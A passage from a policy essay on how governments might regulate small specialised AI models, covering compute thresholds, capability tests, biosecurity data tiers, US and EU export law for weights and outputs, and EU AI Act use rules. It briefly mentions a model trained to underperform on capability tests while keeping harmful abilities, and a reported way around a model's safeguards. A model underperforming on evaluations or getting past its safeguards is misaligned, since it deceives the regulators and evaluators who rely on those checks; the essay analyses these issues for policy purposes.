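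These forecasts probably undercount small models. Kumar and Manning left out companies that modify existing models, and they used a database of notable models, which are, for example, widely cited, expensive or popular. A private engineering model might be none of these. If a regulator set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and counted total compute, it could face many thousands of models, since Puri's leaderboard lists more than 5,000 and includes only open ones.

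### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

People also disagree about where the threshold should be for general models. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, June 2026) proposed federal duties for developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and from automated research and development that could make any of these worse.

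By October, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he said on 30 November that 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP. He also said that large laboratories could absorb compliance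 costs more easily than small firms.

The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's framework partly address this objection, because they would exempt a small firm however much compute it used, provided the bill kept those tests. Sacks's use of the word "eventually" is easier to defend, because more companies will meet both tests as the AI industry grows.

Four days later, Anthropic released information that weakened Sacks's comparison. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of how well its models predict text. The article also states that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and "[i]n many cases they used considerably less" (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum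 LessWrong). According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. By Sacks's reasoning, Anthropic's proposed threshold is therefore at most ten times too low for these models, rather than 100 times.

The disclosure is more of a problem for the state laws. Under California's law, a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of its largest models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves open the possibility that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest series, were trained with more.

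Nesov first guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the estimate after the disclosure. If people who follow these models closely can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator can't rely on outside estimates to tell who is above a threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecasts may also be too high if outsiders have overestimated other developers' compute in the same way.

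Compute thresholds are still somewhat useful for general models, since one set at 10^25 FLOP would probably cover the leading ones for now. But as training methods improve, models below any fixed threshold become more capable, and a government that keeps lowering the threshold will cover a growing number of ordinary developers. None of the thresholds in this dispute would cover ChipNeMo, or even Thomson, whose total compute is probably a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

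### A separate threshold for one field

A lower threshold might work better if it applied to only one kind of data. The revoked US order set one of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Soon after the order came out, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred such models. Only one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was well above the threshold. This protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Training compute in the field was growing eight- to tenfold a year, so more models were likely to cross the threshold soon, and the largest version of ESM3 later did.

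The threshold would therefore have given officials a short list of the largest biological models. It was much less suited to finding dangerous models, since it would have missed the open version of ESM3 and the fine-tuning behind the AI-designed phages. The model that proposed nerve agents in 2022 worked with small molecules, not biological sequences, so the threshold would not have applied to it at any level of compute.

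Epoch AI also found that the word "primarily" creates a loophole. Meta's language model Galactica used more than 10^23 FLOP and was trained partly on protein databases, but most of its training data was text, so it probably fell outside the rule. A developer could train a general model with 10^25 FLOP on every known protein sequence, about 7 billion of them, and still be exempt because the sequences would make up a minority of the training data.

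A similar rule for chip design would miss Nvidia's ChipNeMo because of the same loophole. About 91% of the tokens Nvidia used to adapt the model came from the company's own records. If regulators counted only the adaptation, the model would qualify as trained primarily on chip-design data, but it used only 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. If they counted all of its training, it would exceed the threshold, but Nvidia's records would make up only about 1% of the data.

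Lawmakers could close the loophole by counting any training on listed data, however small its share. Such a rule is harder to write for engineering data than for biological data. Software can recognise a DNA or protein sequence by its format, but a missile company's code and test logs can look much like a car company's.

The table applies each of these thresholds to ChipNeMo.

| Rule | Would it cover ChipNeMo? | Main difficulty |
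|---|---|---|
| Total compute above 10^25 FLOP | No | Total is about 12 times too low |
| Total compute above 10^22 FLOP | Yes | Also covers almost everyone who adapts a recent language model |
| Added compute above 10^22 FLOP | Barely | A slightly smaller dataset avoids it |
| EU modification rule cut to 1% | Yes | Exempts the same work on a base model with more training |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | No | The gap grows every year |
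| 10^23 FLOP, primarily chip-design data | No | Fails on compute or on share of data |

### Testing abilities directly

Several supporters of compute thresholds also want to measure what models can do. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators complement the thresholds with other metrics. Anthropic says the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. The EU can already consider capabilities when it designates a model as having systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose.

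A threshold could be based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that other measures would have to offset.

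Measuring loss would be a poor way to find ChipNeMo. Continued pretraining on Nvidia's records mainly improves a model's predictions of similar records, which outsiders don't have. The model's loss on general text might even rise, because specialised training can erase earlier knowledge. A limit on loss would also miss whatever a company added through reinforcement learning, which used almost half the compute in Thomson's case.

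Experts would have to regularly replace the tasks in the capability tests that Gupta and Reddie want to use alongside compute thresholds, because models improve and old questions end up in training data. Even specialists struggle to keep up with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post from the evaluation group METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A regulator would need a different set of tasks for each technical field, and would need a simulator or a physical test to check some engineering answers.

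Puri supports capability tests but warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them while keeping its harmful abilities. A regulator could also badly underestimate a model by testing it without its usual documents and software, as C3 AI's experiment with general models showed.

Testing every private model would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test detects 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 4 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten investigations would find nothing. The regulator would want to choose which models to test, but compute is a poor basis for choosing among specialised models.

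### Who would test a private model

A capability test can't find a model that nobody has reported. If the regulator does learn of the model, someone still has to test it. The company understands its own records but has little reason to look for dangers that would bring new duties. An outside evaluator is more independent but may know little about reactor control or missile guidance. Government weapons laboratories have staff with the right knowledge and security clearances, but probably not enough of them to examine ordinary industry.

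Under Anthropic's framework, an outside evaluator of a frontier developer would have no financial interest in the company, would get access to its most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and could not keep or disclose confidential information. To stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Building one for a few large developers would be much easier than for thousands of companies in dozens of fields.

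The evaluator and the company would also both have secrets to protect. If the evaluator runs the test on the company's computers, the company can record the questions. If the company hands over the model, it risks losing the weights and any private text the model has memorised. The two could use a secure computer that neither controls, but that would be expensive for a model that cost a few thousand dollars in compute.

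The hardest problem is that evaluators must write questions about knowledge they don't have. A public benchmark on general circuit design would have ranked ChipNeMo below GPT-4, although ChipNeMo was well ahead on questions about Nvidia's own designs. Only people inside Nvidia could have written those questions. An outside test of a model trained on private weapons data could similarly miss the abilities that the data added.

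Outside tests would do better when specialised training improves skills that are already public. An evaluator could give the same questions to the base model and the adapted one and look for large differences. For example, Cisco's small cybersecurity model scored more than three times as high at identifying attackers' techniques as Meta's chat model of the same size. A difference like that would help a regulator decide where to look more closely, though it would not prove that the model was dangerous.

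### Whether to publish the tests

Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers check whether it measures anything useful, and lets companies test their own models before a regulator does. Publishing a benchmark for dangerous abilities could also help attackers. A detailed list of tasks shows which steps experts consider important, and the answers may themselves be harmful. If software can grade the answers, an attacker could use the benchmark for reinforcement learning, to train a model in the abilities the benchmark was meant to detect. A dishonest company could train its model to fail the same questions.

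Secret tests avoid some of these problems but are harder to trust. A company that failed one could not tell whether the questions were fair, and researchers could not find mistakes in the grading. A regulator could publish its methods and some harmless examples while keeping the sensitive questions private. It could also replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones, as Hong and colleagues did in their biology trial. For engineering, it might have a model design a guidance system for a delivery drone. That would test general guidance skill without revealing weapons data, but it could not show whether the model had learned something specific from a missile company's failed tests.

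## Controls on technical data and on models trained on it

Compute thresholds and capability tests both apply to the finished model, but a government could regulate the training data instead. If the danger of a specialised model comes from rare data, the law could attach duties to that data and extend them to any model trained on it. The duties would apply whatever the model's size, and officials would have fewer organisations to watch because few hold such data. Biologists have worked out a detailed proposal of this kind. In engineering, export law already restricts some of these records, but its drafters had blueprints in mind, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models.

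### Five levels of biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank data by how much it could help a model acquire dangerous abilities and tighten access at each level.

| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
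| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as which species they can infect | Users must prove who they are |
| 3 | Data linking human viruses to traits such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance |

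At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to it, and reviewers would check the results before anything left the system. Researchers could train a model there, but they could not take the raw weights away if the data were highly hazardous. The restriction on the data would therefore also apply to the model, without anyone having to measure compute.

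The data behind the AI-designed phages would stay at level 0, because those viruses infect only bacteria. Fine-tuning a model on records of how a human virus spreads would come under strict rules, even if it used as little compute as fine-tuning the phage model.

Bloomfield and colleagues rely partly on the ESM3 filtering experiment and partly on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data. Evo 2 did poorly on prediction tasks involving human viruses, but it improved after some of the same researchers fine-tuned it on human viruses, even on sequences they had held back. This supports the link between data and ability, and shows why a developer's own filtering is weak protection for a model with public weights, since anyone who has the missing data can fine-tune the model on it. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation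 Models* adds that harmful knowledge may survive filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

The scheme assumes that a model gains abilities closely related to its data, and that functional data, which records what a virus does, matters most. Bloomfield and colleagues question this because the phage researchers used only sequences, without functional data. If models can learn dangerous functions from ordinary sequences, much of the hazard would lie in the lower levels and the scheme would need revision.

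An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would cover only newly created data and apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Many existing US biosafety rules apply only to institutions that take government grants, so a drug company's unpublished records may not be covered. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, get a decision by a guaranteed deadline, and be able to appeal.

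### What supporters and critics say

Support for the general idea is broader than support for these five levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), the version of the proposal published in *Science*, they endorsed a more general appeal after the 2025 Asilomar conference.

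Yassif, who signed that appeal and writes for NTI, favours managed access but thinks withdrawing data already on the internet would probably be futile. Controls on new data could still work, in Yassif's view, because most of the data for future models does not exist yet. It remains unclear whether controls limited to data on human pathogens would be enough.

Lifting controls in time for an outbreak could also be difficult. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic critique from the University of Virginia, suggests that early studies of how the new coronavirus bound to human cells might have fallen into levels 3 and 4. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious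 outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to recognise one before anybody knew how far the virus would spread.

Biologists who agree on using tiers haven't settled what belongs in each one. *BioTIER* (2026) uses three sets of topics to specify what AI developers should leave out of training and what their models should refuse to discuss. It describes the lack of a clear definition of hazardous information as a major challenge.

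### Whether engineering data could be graded

Part of the biological scheme would carry over to engineering. The scheme puts functional data in its higher levels, and the same reasoning would grade test logs above drawings, since the logs show how a part behaves when a designer changes it rather than what it looks like. Logs of failed tests might deserve the highest grade, because a rival without them would have to repeat the failures.

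An engineering scheme would serve a different purpose from the biological levels, which are meant to keep hazardous new data off the public web. A missile company's test logs are already off the web, so the scheme would mainly have to deal with what happens after someone trains a model on them. Any grades would also rest on expert judgement, because nobody has published an equivalent of the ESM3 comparison for a weapons model trained with and without flight-test data.

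Governments already grade engineering records by the product they describe. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting states, reserves its tightest restrictions for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. An official can apply this rule to a drawing of a rocket motor by finding out which missile the motor is for. If a model is trained on drawings of forty products, the official has no single product to grade it by.

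Product lists are still a reasonable place to start, because companies know them and have staff who apply them. A grading scheme for AI could add a few kinds of data to each entry, such as large sets of test results, and specify what an owner must do before training a model on them. That would be much less work than grading every engineering record from scratch.

### What US export law controls

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses.

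ITAR and the EAR both cover information as well as objects. Under ITAR, "technical data" is information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defence article. The EAR uses the term "technology" for information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Whether a company needs a licence to share this technology depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. Both regimes exempt information that is already public, but ITAR's exemption is narrower because the information must be available through particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and openly published university research.

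A company can export information without sending it abroad. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. ITAR has a similar rule, but it treats the release as an export to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship. Neither rule applies to releases to US citizens or green card holders, but an engineer on an ordinary work visa counts as a foreign person.

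### From files to weights and answers

The regulations don't specify when training data makes a model's weights controlled, so lawyers have to work this out from definitions written for documents. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* argues that a training dataset may be technical data if it reflects a listed weapon's performance, contains targeting parameters or includes simulations based on controlled missions. It adds that weights "may be" controlled if they reflect such characteristics.

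The inference about datasets is fairly secure because the definition depends on what the information is, not on the file type. The inference about weights is less secure because models differ greatly in how much of their training data they retain. Friling Law also sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to describe the law as broad.

It is also unclear whether weights are technology or software. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, the EAR's deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. If weights resembled object code, a company could give them to a foreign engineer in Texas without making a deemed export, but sending them abroad would still be an export. The article concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

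The law on a model's answers is clearer. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both regimes control information because of its content, regardless of whether an engineer or a model produced it. A correct description of how to build a missile's guidance system is technical data in either case. This reading follows closely from the definitions, although neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on it when the article appeared.

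The Law Reform Institute, working with a former specialist in State Department classification, asked public models from four US developers about several categories of weapons. Every model gave information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category, in response to simple questions with no attempt to evade safeguards. The institute withheld the categories, and nobody checked the answers by building anything. The test is therefore better evidence that public models can output controlled technical data than that their output is dangerous.

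If general models can produce such information from public sources, a model trained on a defence contractor's own files can presumably produce more of it, and more accurately. Just Security concludes that a company that both develops and runs a model is probably the exporter of whatever the model outputs to a foreign user. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

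### Europe and the multilateral rules

In 2026, SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, examined the same problem under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states agree on lists of arms and dual-use items. The EU's dual-use list draws on those lists. Algorithms, training data and models can all be controlled as either software or technology, which have different tests. Software qualifies if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item. Technology qualifies only if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the list.

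These tests exclude most of what goes into a model. A standard learning algorithm has so many uses that it would rarely be required for any listed item. Raw data is also hard to tie to one purpose, but its purpose becomes clearer as engineers select, label and structure it for a task. SIPRI points out that many arms makers collect and label their own training data, which makes it easier to decide whether the result meets the tests. Export control therefore suits private specialised models better than general ones.

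Some states interpret the tests more strictly than others. The EU's dual-use rules treat sending technology electronically out of the EU as an export, but they have no general equivalent of the American rule on sharing technology with foreign staff. A German company could therefore often let a Brazilian engineer in Munich use a model that an American company could not let the same person use in Texas. US and European law also have catch-all rules for unlisted items intended for certain weapons or military uses.

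SIPRI wants governments to publish guidance on when data and models meet the tests, and to add particular sensitive AI technologies to the lists. That would help exporters who want to comply. Some companies and researchers don't realise that they are exporters.

### The US control on model weights, 2025–2026

The United States briefly put model weights on a control list, using training compute to decide which ones. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) notes that the rule exempted models with public weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. It also describes an exception that let companies share controlled weights with permanent regular employees from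 any country if the employer was based in the United States' group of close allies.

ChipNeMo and Thomson both fall far below that threshold. The rule's coverage did not depend on what a model had learned. A model trained on data from secret missile tests would have been exempt, at least from this control, unless its developer had started from one of the largest closed models.

Officials announced in May 2025 that they would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it in November 2026, and states that the rule "has never been enforced". The new regulation restricts chips for foreign data centres that supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Adapting a small model takes little computing power, so that use may not count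 as a significant volume.

### The order that stopped access to Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most powerful models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered people inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter.

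The government was worried that a way around Fable's safeguards could help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had regularly used such notices for chip exports to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The letter applied to all foreigners, although the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

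It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. Export law applies most clearly to weights, but these stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. Some answers may count as controlled information. Access is the weakest basis for control, because export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access.

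Harvard Law Review takes a similar view of access. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because potential access reveals nothing. The deemed-export rule also exempts object code, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. That exemption would weaken an argument Commerce might make, that people can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

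An American legal technology firm with Canadian developers sued the US government (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026), but the government relaxed the controls before any court settled the matter. The Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). It then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

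Commerce issued the order because of what Fable could do, not because of the data it was trained on. The order is still relevant to specialised models because Commerce restricted two named models within hours without using a compute threshold. In principle, Commerce could send such a letter to a small company with a dangerous chemistry model, if it knew the model existed.

Compliance would be easier for that company than it was for Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that Anthropic did not ask users their nationality and that people can easily disguise their location. An employer with 200 engineers usually knows which of them are foreign nationals. R Street also objects that an American user can forward the answers to someone else, which applies to both companies.

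### Nuclear weapons information

The United States treats nuclear weapons information more strictly than any other technical data. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" includes all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for them, and on using such material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if no official has seen or marked it.

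Export control mainly restricts what foreigners may receive, but Americans also need the right clearance and a work-related need to see Restricted Data. A weapons laboratory that trained a model on such data would have to keep the model and its answers on a classified system, and people could use the model only there. Separate Energy Department rules, known as Part 810, restrict transfers of reactor companies' unclassified files to foreigners, including foreign staff in the United States.

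Read literally, the Act could also cover a model that had seen only public physics papers but worked out a correct, still-secret detail of a weapon. It is uncertain how a court would treat such a model. The nearest precedent is from 1979, when the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written the article without access to classified documents, using public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government dropped the case within months, after other people published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law can restrict information assembled this way.

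### A chipmaker with foreign engineers

To see how the export rules combine, suppose the chipmaker from earlier sections is American. Of its 20 billion tokens of internal records, 18 billion concern consumer chips that are on neither control list. Another 1.8 billion concern fast signal converters that Commerce controls because they can be used in radar. The last 0.2 billion concern a custom missile-guidance chip, which is on the Munitions List. The company trains one model on all these records and gives all its engineers access to it.

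Three of them are not US citizens. Ana is a Brazilian in Texas on a work visa, Ravi is an Indian in Texas with a green card, and Jonas is a German in the company's Munich office.

| Event | What the regulations say | What lawyers have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens train the model on the company's own US servers | Nobody foreign receives anything, so there is no export | Nothing |
| Ravi uses the model | He is not a foreign person | Nothing |
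| Ana opens a missile-chip file | A deemed export, which needs State Department authorisation | Nothing |
| The model correctly tells Ana how the missile chip works | Technical data is defined by its content | That the company exported it |
| Ana has an account but asks only about consumer chips | Under the EAR, potential access is not a release | That using the model is not itself a release |
| The company copies the weights to Munich | Sending controlled information abroad is an export | Whether the weights are controlled information |

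The last event is the hardest to judge. Listed records make up 10% of the training data and missile records 1%, but no regulation sets a percentage at which the weights become controlled. The EAR frees many foreign-made products from US control if controlled American content makes up less than a set share of their value, usually 25%. ITAR has no such allowance, so one controlled part can keep a whole machine under control. Neither rule was written for weights, but a cautious lawyer would probably apply ITAR's approach and treat the entire model as a defence item.

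Ana's case also depends on whether the model's answer is true. If the model invented a plausible but false specification, she may have received nothing that anyone could use to build the chip. The company would have to check the answer against its own files to find out, which it probably wouldn't do for every answer.

The company could avoid most of these problems with two models. It would train one on the 18 billion unlisted tokens and open it to everyone, then train another on all the records and limit it to people allowed to see them. For the 13-billion-parameter base model, the extra training takes:

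6 × (13 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^9) ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, that would cost about $1,000. Sorting the files would cost far more, because Just Security estimates that an expert classification typically takes hours. Suppose there are a million files and the project name is enough to classify all but 1% of them. At two hours each, the remaining 10,000 would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work.

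Alternatively, the company could train only on unlisted files and use retrieval, with its permission checks, for the listed ones. This gives up some of the benefit of training on them but keeps them out of the model's weights.

Both designs need supervision. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which defence companies and universities already use. These plans combine staff screening, access controls, training, audits and, for AI, a log of what people ask the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that staff can also reach a restricted model indirectly. If the company's coding agent can call the restricted model, Ana might receive that model's answers without logging in to it.

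### Harmless files that reveal something together

A company that classifies every file correctly can still train a model that reveals sensitive information. Delivery records, maintenance schedules and temperature logs might each be harmless but together reveal how much a weapons plant produces. Just Security makes the same point about public information, which a model can combine into controlled data that appears in none of its sources.

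Sorting files one at a time can't detect what they reveal in combination. Under the 2009 US executive order on classified information, officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new. But someone has to examine the combination first, and 20 billion tokens is too much for a person to read. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that their rules could depend on the quantity of data as well as its type. An engineering rule could similarly require a review when a company assembles a very large set of records on one sensitive product. Reviewers could then query the finished model for revealing answers, although they would need to know roughly what to look for.

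### Synthetic data and data held abroad

Companies increasingly train models on synthetic data, as Thomson Reuters did with text based on its own documents. If a firm uses a language model to rewrite a controlled missile report, the new version is still technical data if it contains the same information. But it no longer has the original's file name, project code and export marking, so a filter that looks for those would miss it. The biological proposal partly covers this problem, because level 1 includes model-predicted protein structures as well as measured ones.

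Simulated data is harder to control because a firm with accurate physics software could generate thousands of test results without using restricted files. The results might still count as controlled if they concern a listed weapon, but a foreign firm with its own simulator would not need American data.

A national law also cannot control records that already exist elsewhere. The Zhousidun ship images, for example, came from public sources. A state with a missile programme has its own test results, so US data controls could keep an American company's knowledge from it but could not stop it from training a model. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. The countries of most concern would have the least reason to adopt such rules for weapons data.

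Controls should be most effective where a few organisations hold data that others would find slow or expensive to recreate. This may be true of decades of engine test results, but not of photographs of ships.

### Finding a violation

Customs officers can inspect physical shipments but can't see an engineer send a file. SIPRI describes transfers of software and technology as much less visible to the authorities, who depend on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Trained models can also be carried by hand, since even ChipNeMo's largest model would fit on a cheap portable drive.

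Data owners are better placed than governments to notice theft. Bloomfield and colleagues list several methods, including records of who opened which data, alerts for unusual downloads, and decoy files that no honest user would need. A company could use all of these for its engineering records. These methods would do little against a company that deliberately breaks the rules, since it would control the logs.

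Investigators may struggle to prove which data a model was trained on. They could ask it about details found only in the controlled files, and a series of correct answers would be strong evidence. A wrong answer would prove little, because the model might have learned general patterns without memorising the details. Hidden markers in a dataset can help trace a leaked copy, but Bloomfield and colleagues say markers are hard to preserve even when people only edit the data.

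## Controls on use and on the physical steps to harm

A government can prevent some of the harm a model could do without knowing what the model learned, or even that it exists. It can regulate particular uses of AI, require approval for finished products, ban certain weapons, or monitor the materials and machines an attacker would need. Most of these rules apply equally to a dangerous design whether an engineer or a specialised model produced it.

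### Uses that the EU bans or treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. These rules depend mainly on what a system is for, so they cover systems built on small models as well as large ones.

The European Commission lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. None of the nine concerns weapons or industrial accidents, so an engineering company is unlikely to break one with a technical model.

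The ninth ban could still be a useful precedent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, bans systems intended to produce such material. It also bans any system that lacks adequate safeguards and would foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, whatever the provider says the system is for. A similar ban on designing chemical weapons might have covered the drug-discovery model that generated designs for nerve agents in 2022. But regulators may need a laboratory to judge a new molecule, while they can judge an image by looking at it.

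The Act permits high-risk uses but attaches duties to them, such as managing risks, keeping records and allowing for human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products, partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament reports that only one standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

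An engineering model would mostly come under these rules as a safety component. The amended definition, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The amendment's preamble adds that software meant solely to optimise performance has no safety function. A model that tunes a gas network to save energy is a difficult case, because it has no safety function but its mistakes might burst a pipe.

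| What the specialised model does | Would the EU's high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Writes scripts for chip designers | No |
| Disconnects overloaded power lines to prevent fires | Probably, from December 2027 |
| Tunes a gas network to save energy | Only if its failure would endanger people or property |
| Prevents excess pressure in an industrial boiler | Yes, from August 2028, if the boiler needs an outside assessment |
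| Adjusts an airliner's engine in flight | Not directly, because aviation law sets the duties |
| Proposes toxic molecules | No |
| Guides a missile | No, because military use is exempt |

Halstead points out that Annex III does not include help with biological weapons. The Commission can't add a new area to the annex by itself and would have to propose one to the Parliament and the member states.

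Unlike the duties on general-purpose models, the high-risk duties clearly cover a company that builds a system only for itself, because the Act counts "own use" as putting a system into service. But they won't cover systems already in service on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that installed a model in mid-2027 might stay outside the rules for years. It is unclear whether retraining it on new data would count as a significant change.

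### Exemptions for defence and research

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers a private missile manufacturer as well as a defence ministry. But an engine company that uses one model for both fighters and airliners could not rely on the exemption for the airliner work.

The boundary is less clear for security work. The public law site Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the exemption does not mention. A model that detects sabotage at power stations could arguably serve either. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, justifies the military exemption partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework.

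There are also two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and their output. A university's protein model could qualify, even if it produced a dangerous design. A chipmaker would have more trouble claiming it for a model that helps make products for sale. The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could experiment with a plant controller in simulation, but would lose this exemption once it tested the controller on a working plant.

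### A fan blade before an aviation authority

Product regulators can catch some dangerous designs without knowing that AI was involved. Suppose an engine maker trains a model on decades of test records and uses it to design a lighter fan blade for an airliner. An aviation authority has to approve the engine before airlines can use it. The company submits drawings, material specifications, stress calculations and test results. In one standard test, engineers break off a blade at high speed to check that the engine's casing contains the fragments.

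The authority would not ordinarily see the model, its training data, the designs engineers rejected, or the model's other uses. If the same model could help design an engine for a cruise missile, the application would not reveal it. The authority's job is to prevent accidents, so it would have no reason to look. A nuclear safety authority reviewing a new reactor part would miss much the same information.

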